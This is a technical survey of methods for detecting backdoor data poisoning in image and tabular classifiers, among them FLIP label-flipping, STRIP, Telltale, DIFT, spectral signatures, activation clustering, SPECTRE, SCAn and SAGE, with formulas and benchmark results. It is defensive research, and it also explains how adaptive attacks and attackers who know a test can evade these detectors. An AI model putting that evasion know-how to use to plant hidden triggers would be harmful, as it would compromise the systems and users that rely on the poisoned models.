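An outside encoder's features might still reflect a trigger, especially a large or high-contrast one. Images of patched airplanes could then form a separate group within the class, which a detector might find without checking whether their labels are correct. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't check in advance whether the encoder responds to it.

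### What label-only attacks show about feature spaces

An attack called FLIP changes training labels but not the images. The attacker first trains models on a copy of the data that contains an ordinary trigger-based backdoor, and records how their weights change during training. The attacker then searches for labels that, when paired with the unaltered images, would make a new model's weights change in the same way. Finally, the attacker flips the labels for which this search most strongly favours a wrong class. The victim's model learns to respond to the trigger even though no training image contains it.

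In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) used FLIP to test how much a label check depends on its features. They flipped 1,500 CIFAR-10 labels, or 3% of the dataset. A ResNet-32 trained on the altered dataset classified 99.7% of triggered trucks as deer. They then ran the same detectors on different feature vectors for the same images and labels.

One of these detectors, similar to Deep k-NN, measures how many of an image's nearest neighbours have a different label. If $a_i$ of the $k$ images nearest to image $i$ share its label, the score is

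$$d(i) = 1 - \frac{a_i}{k}.$$

If 18 of 20 neighbours have a different label, the score is 0.9. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, Dey and Islam used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. AUROC is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

When the attack relabelled dogs as "cat", the neighbour test scored 0.546 on features from the poisoned model and 0.967 on features from DINOv2, a public image encoder trained without labels. The poisoned model had learned to fit the false labels, so its features placed the mislabelled dogs close to images labelled "cat". Most of their neighbours therefore had the same label, which left the test almost nothing to detect.

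Dey and Islam showed in a control experiment that ResNet-32 features can work for this purpose. When they trained the same network on correct labels and used its features to check the poisoned labels, the score rose to 0.995. A real defender could not do this, because anyone with correct labels would not need the check.

The researchers also compared detectors by average precision, which is higher when poisoned images are nearer the top of the ranking. A random ranking would score about 0.03 here. The table compares the neighbour test with a prototype test, which checks whether an image is closer to the average of another class than to the average of its own.

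| Test and class pair | Poisoned ResNet-32 | Small DINOv2 | Larger DINOv2 | ResNet-32 trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours, truck to deer | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Neighbours, dog to cat | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Prototypes, truck to deer | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Prototypes, dog to cat | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

Dey and Islam conclude that the feature space determines the result. It clearly matters more than the choice between these two tests, neither of which works well on the poisoned model's features. But when the features are good, the choice of test matters too. With the small DINOv2 encoder, switching from the neighbour test to the prototype test doubles the average precision on dogs and cats.

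Their conclusion also doesn't extend to detectors that look for unusual groups within a class. On the dog-to-cat attack, activation clustering, which splits a class into two groups, scored an AUROC of 0.903 on the poisoned model's features and 0.122 on DINOv2's. They attribute the structure in the poisoned model to the trigger it has learned. Since no training image contained the trigger, a simpler explanation is that the network fitted the mislabelled dogs as a distinct group within "cat". DINOv2 wasn't trained to separate them from real cats in that way, and its features split the class almost evenly.

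The choice of encoder therefore depends on the test that follows. A test that looks for wrong labels needs features from an encoder that wasn't trained on the suspect labels, while a test that looks for a separate group within a class may need features from a model that has learned the attack. This is a reason to prefer the suspect model to an outside encoder for clean-label attacks, but the experiment does not test that preference directly because FLIP's images contain no triggers.

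Better rankings did not always produce safer models. Dey and Islam removed the same number of dog-to-cat images with the prototype test and with Confident Learning, an established method for finding label errors. Confident Learning had a slightly higher AUROC (0.959 against 0.951), but after retraining, the attack succeeded on 67.3% of dog images containing the trigger, compared with 25.7% for the prototype test. The two measures can disagree because AUROC covers the entire ranking, while deletion affects only its top few per cent.

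How well an outside encoder works also depends on the classes. Dey and Islam counted the images that an attacker could relabel without the new label conflicting with those of most neighbouring images. They found 265 dogs that could be relabelled as cats, but no trucks that could be relabelled as deer. The prototype test cut the success rate of the truck-to-deer attack to 0.2%. In the three other pairs, where the count was above zero, about a quarter of the triggered images were still classified as the target class. Only one of the four pairs had a count of zero, so the count is promising as a warning sign but not yet a reliable predictor.

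An attacker who knows the test can evade it even more often. When Dey and Islam let the attacker choose dog-to-cat flips that would score low on the prototype test, that test caught 1.4% of them, while the neighbour test caught 58.5%.

DINOv2 is a convenient choice for CIFAR-10. Computing its features for all 50,000 images took about 8% as long as training the ResNet-32, whereas features from the suspect model require a full training run. But even without further training, DINOv2 features classify CIFAR-10 images with 96.3% accuracy in a nearest-neighbour test. Medical scans or satellite images may be much less like the images DINOv2 was trained on, and nobody has repeated the comparison on them. All the results come from one dataset, one small network and one working trigger.

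### Predictions under perturbation

A detector can also test how the model's predictions change when the input changes, without using the model's internal activations. STRIP, a 2019 method originally designed to check inputs to a deployed model, blends a suspect image with other images. If a patched frog image is blended separately with images of a truck, a horse and a ship, the white square may remain visible in all three blends. If the backdoor is strong, the model still predicts "airplane" for each one. Blends of an ordinary frog image don't contain the square, and the model's predictions for them vary more and are less confident.

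STRIP measures this uncertainty as entropy. If $x'_1,\dots,x'_N$ are the mixtures made from image $x$, and $p_c(x'_n)$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$ for mixture $n$, then

$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_c p_c(x'_n)\log_2 p_c(x'_n).$$

A model's prediction has an entropy of zero when the model is certain of one class, and about 3.3 bits when it gives all ten CIFAR-10 classes equal probability. STRIP flags images whose predictions have unusually low entropy.

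STRIP depends on the trigger surviving when images are mixed. In Qi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, it caught 100% of the images with a patch trigger but only 14.0% of those with a blended trigger, at a false positive rate of about 10%. Random flagging at that rate would have caught about 10%. A blended trigger is a faint second picture spread over the whole image, so mixing in a third picture dilutes it.

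Even with the perfect result on the patch, only about 3% of the flagged images would be poisoned, because the test had 150 poisoned images and an FPR of 10% adds nearly 5,000 clean ones. Changing the threshold can alter this percentage but can't restore a trigger that the mixing has obscured. Luo and colleagues found a similar weakness with WaNet, whose warp also covers the whole image. After they removed the images that STRIP flagged and retrained the model, the attack still succeeded 83.7% of the time.

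### Training curves in the frequency domain

The loss on a training sample measures how badly the model predicts that sample's label. Recording it after each epoch gives a curve that shows how the model learned the sample. This requires neither access to hidden layers nor grouping samples by class.

Gao, Peng and colleagues found in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* that flagging samples whose loss falls quickly fails for some attacks. This simple rule assumes that a trigger is easier to learn than the shape of an object. Images poisoned with an ordinary patch did have lower losses than clean ones. But poisoned images often had higher losses when the attacker wanted the patch to work only on airplanes and added cover samples from other classes. They also often had higher losses under Narcissus, a clean-label attack that optimises its trigger to resemble features of the target class.

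The final loss alone can also be a poor guide. In Dey and Islam's dog-to-cat test, catching 90% of the flipped labels by loss would have meant deleting 29,393 clean images. Gao and colleagues' detector, Telltale, which they presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2025, uses the shape of the curve instead. It works in five steps:

1. Train an ordinary model on the suspect data and record every sample's loss at every epoch.
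2. Discard the part of the curve before the validation loss levels off. For a patch attack on CIFAR-10, this left epochs 93 to 120.
3. Compress the remaining values into a shorter vector $z$ with an LSTM autoencoder, a network that learns to summarise a sequence and reconstruct it.
4. Apply a Fourier transform to the compressed vector and keep both the amplitude and the phase of each component.
5. Run DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance, and flag the samples it separates from the main group.

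For a compressed vector with $m$ entries, the transform in step four is

$$Z_k = \sum_{j=0}^{m-1} z_j\,e^{-2\pi i jk/m}.$$

The amplitude is $|Z_k|$, and the phase is the angle of $Z_k$. Because the autoencoder runs before the transform, these frequencies don't correspond directly to how fast the loss rises and falls between epochs. The main justification Gao and colleagues give for the transform is that it moves poisoned and clean samples further apart.

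The table gives their CIFAR-10 results. The paper calls TPR "detection accuracy".

| Attack | Poisoning rate | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 1% | 99.90% | 0.17% |
| Blend | 1% | 99.75% | 0.14% |
| ISSBA, hidden message | 1% | 97.20% | 0.23% |
| WaNet, slight warp | 5% | 97.32% | 0.22% |
| Patch that works on one source class | 1% | 97.35% | 0.31% |
| Narcissus, clean-label | 0.05% | 96.00% | 0.61% |
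| Adap-Blend | 0.3% | 95.33% | 1.97% |
| No poison | 0% | n/a | 1.24% |

These are strong results, especially without a verified clean set. On Narcissus, confusion training caught only 12% of the poisoned images. ASSET, another detector that trains a special model, caught 90.7% but also flagged 37% of the images in an unpoisoned CIFAR-10. The paper's abstract overstates Telltale's consistency by reporting an FPR of at most 0.61% and a TPR of at least 95.52% in every test. The FPR reached 1.97% on Adap-Blend, and the TPR was 94.65% on a set of spoken digits.

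Telltale flagged 24 of the 25 images poisoned by Narcissus, but it also flagged about 305 clean ones, so only about 7% of those flagged were poisoned. A defender would lose little data by deleting all the flagged images but could not treat a flag as proof of tampering.

Telltale's miss count may overstate how much its misses matter. It missed 67 WaNet images, but the poisoned model did not assign 40 of them to the target class. Gao and colleagues infer that those 40 contributed little to the backdoor. If the model hasn't learned the trigger from a sample, the sample's loss curve may resemble a clean sample's.

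The detector depends on all its steps. Using the full curve lowered the TPR on a patch attack from 99.9% to 90.2% and raised the FPR from 0.17% to 2.13%. Omitting the Fourier transform raised the FPR to 40.1%, and omitting the autoencoder raised it to 35.3%. DBSCAN groups points that lie within a fixed radius of one another, so some of these errors may have occurred because the radius no longer suited the features. The radius may also be unsuitable for another dataset, although Gao and colleagues report good results on several others.

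Adap-Blend targets hidden activations, not loss curves, so the experiments do not show what an attacker could achieve by choosing poisoned samples whose loss curves resemble those of clean samples.

Loss curves also work as features when the data has no classes. Gao and colleagues trained a model to estimate people's ages from photographs after adding a white square to 1% of the faces and changing their age labels to 50. Telltale detected every poisoned photograph, with an FPR of 0.04%. A detector that groups samples by label would first have to divide the ages into artificial classes.

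### Data without labels

Contrastive learning trains an encoder on unlabelled images. It usually makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. Training moves the vectors for these two copies closer together and pushes vectors for different images apart.

An attacker can add a trigger to 500 airplane photographs and publish them for someone to collect. Both copies of each photograph contain the airplane and the trigger, so the encoder can learn to associate the two. If another team later uses this encoder to build a classifier, the encoder may give a photograph of a frog with the trigger a vector close to those of airplanes. The classifier can then label the frog as an airplane, even if all its training labels are correct.

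When the training data has no labels to check, a detector also can't compare each airplane image only with other airplane images. In a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, 500 poisoned airplane images would make up 10% of the airplane images but only 1% of the dataset.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues, in *DIFT*, look for unusually dense groups instead. Poisoned images share a trigger that is easy to learn, and the encoder tends to place them very close together. For an image with vector $x_i$, let $d_k(x_i)$ be the distance to its $k$th nearest neighbour. The local density is then

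$$\rho_i = \frac{1}{d_k(x_i)}.$$

DIFT, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, starts with the images of highest density. Some will be ordinary photographs that resemble one another, so it compares each candidate with a small set of trusted images, ten from every class. A clean image should be fairly close to the trusted images of at least one class, so DIFT keeps only the candidates that are far from all the trusted images as suspects. It repeats this check during training until the list of suspects stops changing, then adds similar images that the density test may have missed. The training data needs no labels, but the defender must know the classes and have labelled examples of each.

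The researchers also give a mathematical argument for why poisoned images should cluster. They assume that adding the trigger brings images closer together in the feature space, which is much of what they want to show, so their experiments are more persuasive. The experiments used CTRL, an attack that strengthens chosen frequencies in an image, at a poisoning rate of 1%. With an encoder trained by SimCLR, a common contrastive method, DIFT lowered the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.0% to 2.0%, while accuracy fell from 87.4% to 87.0%. Clustering the features with DBSCAN and retraining left the attack success rate at 47.4%.

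Detection accounts for only part of that improvement. DIFT finds suspect images while the encoder is still training, after it has already learned some of the backdoor. DIFT therefore fine-tunes the encoder to spread the suspect images apart before training continues on the remaining data. Without this step, the attack still succeeded 86.4% of the time.

Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, propose checking image collections before training begins. They pass each image through ImageBind, a pre-trained encoder, and train a standard classifier to distinguish clean features from poisoned ones. In their tests on 176,200 images and three kinds of adversarial attack, a support vector machine performed best. The method works without information about what an image shows, but training the classifier requires examples of poisoned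 images. They suggest adding a detector for each new attack, which a defender can do only after obtaining examples of that attack.

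## Scoring features with outlier and clustering methods

In the running example, a ResNet18 turns the 5,500 images labelled "airplane" into 5,500 vectors of 512 numbers. Of these, 500 come from patched images of frogs, trucks and other objects, and the defender has to find them. Four post-hoc methods dominate the literature: spectral signatures, activation clustering, SPECTRE and SCAn. Each examines one class at a time and assumes that the poisoned images in the target class have a different average vector from the clean ones.

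### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Madry proposed this method in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). It scores an image by its distance from the class average, measured along the direction in which the class varies most. The procedure is the same for images as for the source-code models in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025):

1. Train a model on the suspect data in the ordinary way.
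2. For each class $c$, compute the average $\mu_c$ of the vectors $h(x_i)$.
3. Subtract $\mu_c$ from every vector in the class and stack the results as the rows of a matrix $M_c$.
4. Find the top right singular vector $v_c$ of $M_c$, which is the unit vector $v$ that maximises $\lVert M_c v\rVert^2$.
5. Project each centred vector onto $v_c$ and square the result:

$$\tau_i = \left(v_c^\top\,(h(x_i)-\mu_c)\right)^2$$

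The defender removes the images with the highest scores and retrains. The score has to be squared because $v_c$ and $-v_c$ are equally valid singular vectors, so the sign of a projection does not show which side the poison is on. Wu and colleagues describe a version that uses several top singular vectors instead of one. Training the model takes most of the computing time. Qi and colleagues measured 77 minutes for the whole method on CIFAR-10 with one graphics card.

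The method assumes that poison makes up less than half of the class and that it adds enough variance to determine $v_c$. Tran, Li and Madry checked the second assumption by comparing the top three singular values of a class before and after adding poison, and found a significant increase. In their attacks, however, all the poisoned images came from a single source class, such as airplanes relabelled as birds. These images shared an object as well as a trigger, which probably made them easier to separate than patched images from nine different classes.

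### How contamination changes the score

The calculation here is this report's own derivation. Let $e$ be the share of the class that is poisoned, and let the poisoned and clean averages lie a distance $D$ apart along $v_c$. If the clean average is at 0 and the poisoned average at $D$, the class average is at $eD$. Centring moves the clean average to $-eD$ and the poisoned average to $(1-e)D$. Ignoring the spread within each group, the mean squared projections are

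$$\text{clean: } e^2D^2, \qquad \text{poisoned: } (1-e)^2D^2.$$

| Contamination | Example | Clean score | Poisoned score | Poisoned ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1% | 500 poisoned and 5,000 clean images | 0.008 D² | 0.826 D² | 100 |
| 33.3% | 2,500 poisoned and 5,000 clean images | 0.111 D² | 0.444 D² | 4 |
| 50% | 500 poisoned and 500 clean images | 0.250 D² | 0.250 D² | 1 |
| 83.3% | 2,500 poisoned and 500 clean images | 0.694 D² | 0.028 D² | 0.04 |

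At 50% contamination the scores are equal, and above that the clean images score higher, so the defender deletes them and keeps the poison. The CIFAR-100 attack described earlier is an example, with about 2,500 poisoned images in a class of 500. If there is too little poison, ordinary variation may determine $v_c$ instead.

Spread within the groups also causes errors. Suppose both groups are normally distributed along $v_c$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $D = 3\sigma$. At 9.1% contamination, removing the 750 highest-scoring images catches about 400 of the 500 poisoned images but also removes about 350 clean ones. About 270 of those clean images lie on the side away from the poison and score highly only because of the squaring. A defender who knew which side to search would catch about 460 poisoned images by removing the same number.

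### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, split each class into two groups instead of ranking its images. They first reduce the last-layer vectors to a few dimensions with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent directions. They found that it worked better than principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance. They then run k-means with $k=2$ on the reduced vectors $z_i$. This algorithm looks for the two clusters $C_1$ and $C_2$, with averages $m_1$ and $m_2$, that minimise

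$$\sum_{k=1}^{2}\;\sum_{i\in C_k}\lVert z_i-m_k\rVert^2.$$

They tested the method on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. In the traffic-sign attack, stop signs with a sticker were labeled "speed limit", and in the text attack, positive reviews ending in a fixed signature were labeled "negative". Over 99% of the poisoned samples fell into a different cluster from the clean ones.

Because k-means returns two clusters even for a clean class, the defender also needs a way to judge them. Besides comparing cluster sizes, Chen and colleagues propose the silhouette score. For sample $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b_i$ its average distance to the other cluster. Its silhouette is

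$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}.$$

The class average is near 1 when the clusters are compact and far apart. On the three datasets tested, a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 separated poisoned classes from clean ones.

Another check, which takes more compute, is to retrain the model without a suspect cluster and then classify the removed samples. Let $l$ be the number classified as the label they have in the training data, and $p$ the number classified as the most common other label. The cluster counts as poisoned if $l/p$ is below 1. A model trained without the patch should classify most patched frogs labeled "airplane" as frogs, which gives a low ratio. In a clean-label attack, though, it would probably classify patched airplanes as airplanes, so the check would miss the poisoned cluster.

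Chen and colleagues also suggest showing a person the average image of each cluster. In their digit experiment, the average image of one cluster labelled "0" looked like a 9.

K-means can miss small groups of poisoned examples, because it minimizes total squared distance and a small group contributes little to that total. In the notation of the earlier calculation, separating the poison reduces the average squared distance by $e(1-e)D^2$. Cutting a normally distributed class in half along an ordinary direction with standard deviation $\sigma$ reduces it by $2\sigma^2/\pi$, or about $0.64\sigma^2$. The poison split gives the larger reduction only if $D$ exceeds about $1.7\sigma$ at 30% contamination, $2.8\sigma$ at 9.1% and $4.7\sigma$ at 2.9%. These thresholds assume that dimensionality reduction leaves the scale of each direction unchanged, but ICA often rescales them.

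### SPECTRE

SPECTRE, which Hayase and co-workers introduced in 2021, addresses the case where ordinary variation hides the poison. Suppose clean airplane images have a variance of 25 along a background direction and 1 along a direction that responds to the patch. At 2.9% contamination, a gap of 5 between the clean and poisoned means along the patch direction adds a variance of only 0.71. The background direction still has the larger variance, so spectral signatures would rank the images by background.

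Whitening rescales the features so that clean images have a variance of 1 in every direction. In this example, the background variance becomes 1 and the patch direction, at 1.71, now stands out. The rescaling needs the covariance of the clean images, which the defender cannot compute directly. Using the covariance of the whole class would defeat the purpose, because it would scale the patch direction down to 1 as well. SPECTRE therefore uses robust estimates of the mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$, which a minority of outliers cannot shift very far:

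$$\tilde h_i=\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(h_i-\hat\mu)$$

Robust centring also helps with the problem in the two-group calculation. If $\hat\mu$ stays at the clean average, clean images remain near 0 and poisoned ones near $D$, even at 33.3% contamination. Robust centring still requires most of the images to be clean.

SPECTRE then computes a quantum-entropy (QUE) score, so called because its derivation uses a measure of entropy from quantum physics. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) analyses the score, which in a common notation is

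$$\tau_i=\frac{\tilde h_i^\top Q_\beta\,\tilde h_i}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q_\beta)},\qquad Q_\beta=\exp\!\left(\frac{\beta\,(\tilde\Sigma-I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert-1}\right).$$

Here $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the whitened vectors in the class, including the poisoned ones, and $I$ is the identity matrix. With $\beta=0$, every direction has equal weight and the score is proportional to the squared length of $\tilde h_i$. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, the score depends only on the top direction, as in spectral signatures.

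Intermediate values of $\beta$ are useful when outliers lie in several directions. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019) starts from the observation that, if the clean covariance is at most the identity, outliers must cause any variance far above 1. Suppose two directions have variances of 5 and 4 and all the others have a variance of 1. With $\beta=4$, the first two directions get 54.6 and 20.1 times the weight of each remaining direction, so an outlier along the second can still receive a high score. Spectral signatures with one singular vector would ignore that direction.

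### SCAn

SCAn tests whether a class looks like one group of images or two. Its original paper, *Demon in the Variant* (2019), models the vectors in a class as normally distributed around an average, with a covariance matrix $S$ shared by every class. Sharing $S$ lets the defender estimate normal variation from a small verified clean set spread over many classes.

Under the one-group hypothesis, all the vectors in a class have the same mean $\mu$. Under the two-group hypothesis, each vector belongs to a group $g(i)$ with its own mean. For a fixed $S$ and a given split, twice the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

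$$J=\sum_i\left[(h_i-\mu)^\top S^{-1}(h_i-\mu)-(h_i-\mu_{g(i)})^\top S^{-1}(h_i-\mu_{g(i)})\right].$$

If the split matches the poison exactly, this simplifies to

$$J=n\,e(1-e)\,D_S^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of images in the class and $D_S$ is the distance between the two averages in units of normal variation. In the running example, $J$ is about $455\,D_S^2$. The evidence grows with the size of the class, so a gap too small to identify individual images may still expose the class as a whole. But a good split improves the fit of a clean class too, so a large $J$ is meaningful only in comparison with what clean classes produce. A class with two natural groups, such as airplanes in flight and airplanes on the ground, could also cause a false alarm.

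In *Demon in the Variant*, a clean set of 1% of the training data was enough to defeat attacks with up to eight triggers. All the tests used images. Qi and colleagues later adapted the idea to choose which classes their detector should search. They reduce the vectors to two dimensions, let each group have its own covariance, and mark a class as suspicious if the average likelihood per image more than doubles with two groups instead of one.

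### The four methods in the 2023 benchmark

The tables give the true and false positive rates that Qi and colleagues measured, averaged over three runs.

**CIFAR-10 (TPR / FPR, %)**

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | SCAn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 0% | n/a / 15.0 | n/a / 3.5 | n/a / 7.5 | n/a / 2.4 |
| BadNets | 0.3% | 100 / 4.2 | 100 / 2.5 | 100 / 2.0 | 100 / 1.5 |
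| Blend | 0.3% | 91.8 / 4.2 | 65.6 / 3.6 | 100 / 2.0 | 93.1 / 0 |
| Trojan | 0.3% | 18.0 / 4.5 | 0 / 3.5 | 100 / 2.0 | 100 / 1.9 |
| CL | 0.3% | 58.7 / 4.3 | 0 / 5.6 | 100 / 2.0 | 100 / 1.9 |
| SIG | 2% | 99.0 / 28.6 | 99.5 / 2.6 | 99.0 / 13.3 | 98.0 / 0 |
| Dynamic | 0.3% | 68.0 / 4.3 | 0 / 4.8 | 100 / 2.0 | 96.0 / 0 |
| ISSBA | 2% | 94.7 / 28.7 | 93.1 / 3.1 | 92.8 / 9.3 | 92.4 / 0 |
| WaNet | 5% | 87.2 / 48.0 | 94.8 / 3.8 | 88.7 / 22.7 | 87.7 / 0 |
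| TaCT | 0.3% | 25.3 / 4.4 | 0 / 4.5 | 100 / 2.0 | 0 / 1.6 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.3% | 1.1 / 4.5 | 0 / 2.8 | 77.8 / 2.0 | 0 / 2.0 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.3% | 51.6 / 4.4 | 0 / 3.6 | 90.2 / 2.0 | 0 / 1.6 |

**GTSRB (TPR / FPR, %)**

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | SCAn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 0% | n/a / 39.1 | n/a / 7.1 | n/a / 3.1 | n/a / 2.1 |
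| BadNets | 1% | 98.0 / 38.3 | 97.0 / 7.1 | 98.4 / 7.1 | 99.0 / 0.9 |
| Blend | 1% | 93.7 / 38.4 | 95.6 / 8.9 | 98.7 / 8.1 | 95.5 / 2.3 |
| Trojan | 1% | 97.9 / 38.3 | 98.7 / 5.8 | 100 / 6.5 | 100 / 0.2 |
| SIG | 2% | 61.2 / 49.8 | 80.2 / 8.1 | 39.1 / 8.5 | 64.3 / 1.0 |
| Dynamic | 0.3% | 91.6 / 17.8 | 86.6 / 8.1 | 98.3 / 3.0 | 78.5 / 1.0 |
| WaNet | 5% | 54.0 / 49.7 | 0 / 3.3 | 0 / 10.2 | 93.1 / 1.6 |
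| TaCT | 0.5% | 98.7 / 25.3 | 99.5 / 9.6 | 0 / 5.5 | 100 / 2.6 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.3% | 64.7 / 25.4 | 0 / 4.1 | 0 / 3.7 | 0 / 0.8 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.5% | 43.4 / 17.9 | 0 / 6.9 | 0 / 3.5 | 0 / 0.8 |

SPECTRE met the benchmark's 80% standard in 14 of the 20 poisoned settings, SCAn in 13, and spectral signatures and activation clustering in 10 each. SPECTRE did much better on CIFAR-10, where it succeeded in 10 of 11 settings, than on GTSRB, where it succeeded in 4 of 9.

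SPECTRE's detection rate on WaNet, the warping attack, fell from 88.7% to zero. The 88.7% is less impressive than it looks because SPECTRE's quota allowed it to remove half of the images in each of five classes, so a random choice within the target class would have caught half of the poison. SPECTRE also removed about 10,800 clean images, while SCAn caught almost as much poison with a false positive rate that rounds to zero.

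On GTSRB, a 5% poisoning rate means about 1,960 images, which would make up 68% of a target class of average size and violate the assumption that most images in a class are clean. A mistake in choosing classes probably contributed too. The benchmark let SPECTRE remove images only from the half of the classes with the highest QUE scores, and a TPR of zero suggests that the target class was not among them, unless it was much larger than average. Removing half of an average-sized target class would have caught at least 500 poisoned images, because the class would not contain enough clean ones to fill the quota.

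Activation clustering had a TPR of 0% against the Trojan attack on CIFAR-10 and 98.7% on GTSRB, but the datasets were poisoned at different rates. Poison makes up about 2.9% of the target class on CIFAR-10 and around 30% of an average class on GTSRB, which makes it much easier for k-means to find. This difference can't fully explain the results, because the method caught every BadNets image on CIFAR-10 at the same 2.9%.

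The 0% figure may also be an error. Qi and colleagues report that retraining after activation clustering cut the Trojan attack's success rate from 99.9% to 1.7%, which is hard to explain if all 150 poisoned images remained. In the five other CIFAR-10 settings with a TPR of 0%, the attack still succeeded at least 78.7% of the time.

An average detection rate can hide the fact that a method works in some runs and fails completely in others. On Blend, activation clustering had an average TPR of 65.6% with a standard deviation of 46.4 points. It would produce those figures if it caught about 98% of the poison in two runs and none in the third. In that case, a defender who trained only one model couldn't tell whether the method had worked.

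All four methods depend on a separation between poisoned and clean features, which adaptive attacks can suppress. Activation clustering and SCAn detected no poisoned samples from Adap-Patch or Adap-Blend on CIFAR-10 or GTSRB, while SPECTRE did fairly well on CIFAR-10 but detected none on GTSRB. The published poisoning rates for these two attacks on GTSRB may be swapped, because the quota for spectral signatures depends on the poisoning rate, yet its false positive rate is higher for the attack with the lower listed rate.

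### Scoring against verified examples

All four methods look for structure within a class without prior information about what the poison looks like. SAGE, which Han and colleagues published in 2026, starts from a few examples that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned. On CIFAR-10, the default is two clean images from each class and two poisoned images, for a total of 22.

SAGE trains its encoder on CIFAR-100, a separate dataset, so the suspect data cannot influence it. The encoder turns each image into a vector $z_i$ of 256 numbers. Let $g_j$ be 1 if verified example $j$ is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The score of a new image is a weighted average of these values over the verified set $G$:

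$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_{j\in G}\exp(\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j))\,g_j}{\sum_{j\in G}\exp(\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j))}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and $\tau$ controls how much the closest examples dominate. SAGE removes images that score at least 0.5. It would remove an image equally similar to all 20 clean examples only if the image's similarity to the two poisoned ones were higher by at least $\ln(10)/\tau$. The paper gives $\tau$ as about 13 in one experiment and 3.5 in another with apparently the same settings. The required margin is 0.18 in the first and 0.65 in the second, so the difference matters to anyone trying to reproduce the method.

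Han and colleagues compared SAGE with several detectors on four clean-label backdoor attacks, each of which poisoned 10% of a CIFAR-10 class. The table gives the attack success rate after cleaning and retraining, averaged over ten runs.

| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Confusion training | FLARE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 4.3% | 12.4% | 9.9% | 4.5% | 13.1% |
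| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 89.2% | 89.6% | 80.7% | 7.0% | 27.2% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 93.8% | 56.1% | 56.8% | 10.2% | 46.2% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 93.8% | 76.1% | 76.1% | 7.2% | 34.0% |

Activation clustering worked well on Narcissus and had almost no effect on the three Wicked attacks. Contamination was the same in all four, so the difference must come from how the model represents the poisoned images. Attack success rates were low after FLARE, but the retrained models classified only 46% to 55% of ordinary test images correctly. SAGE kept accuracy between 92.8% and 94.9% but left a serious backdoor, which worked on 27% to 46% of triggered images.

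SAGE's headline result, finding at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average, comes from attacks without a trigger, which aim to make a model misclassify one chosen image. Han and colleagues do not report how many poisoned images it found in the backdoor attacks. In the triggerless tests, SAGE wrongly removed about 180 to 220 clean images when its clean examples included the same number from every class, compared with 1,500 to 2,200 when they were a random sample.

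Finding the two poisoned examples may be the hardest part. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a perfect inspector would need to check about 200 random images to find two. If inspectors miss 86% of poisoned images, as in the annotation study described earlier, they would need to check about 1,430 and would mistakenly label some poisoned images as clean. The experiments do not test SAGE with mistakes in the verified set. SAGE is therefore best suited to a team that has already confirmed some poison, for example while investigating an incident.

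### Clustering tabular security data

Security classifiers often use tabular measurements, such as connection counts or properties of a program file, and many are decision-tree models, which have no hidden layers to supply features. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz et al., 2024) reports that earlier attempts to run activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE directly on malware measurements were ineffective. It proposes an alternative that needs neither a neural network nor a verified clean dataset.

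The method targets clean-label attacks, in which the attacker adds a trigger to harmless samples so that the classifier will later accept malicious ones. It relies on the observation that effective triggers in this field use measurements that strongly influence the classifier. A decision tree selects the most informative measurements, reducing their number from about 1,100 to 4 for network traffic and from about 2,300 to 16 for malware. OPTICS, an algorithm related to DBSCAN that works better on groups of different densities, then clusters the samples labelled "benign".

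To score the clusters, the defender trains a classifier on the largest one, which should be clean, together with all the samples labelled "malicious". The score of every other cluster $C_j$ is its average loss under that classifier $f$:

$$L(C_j)=\frac{1}{|C_j|}\sum_{x\in C_j}\ell\big(f(x),\text{benign}\big)$$

A low loss means the cluster resembles the benign data already in use. The defender adds the 5% of clusters with the lowest loss, retrains the model and scores the rest again. Once 80% of the clusters are in the training set, the defender treats the rest as suspicious. This takes about 16 rounds, which requires much less compute than training a separate model for each of the roughly 700 clusters in one of the experiments.

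Severi and colleagues tested the method on a botnet-detection dataset with poisoning rates of up to 5%. After they removed the suspicious clusters, average attack success rates ranged from 0% to 6.45%. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.02% to 0.21% of benign traffic as malicious, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 86% to 97% on ordinary test data. More poisoned samples went undetected when the trigger was designed to resemble normal traffic, but that attack was also less effective.

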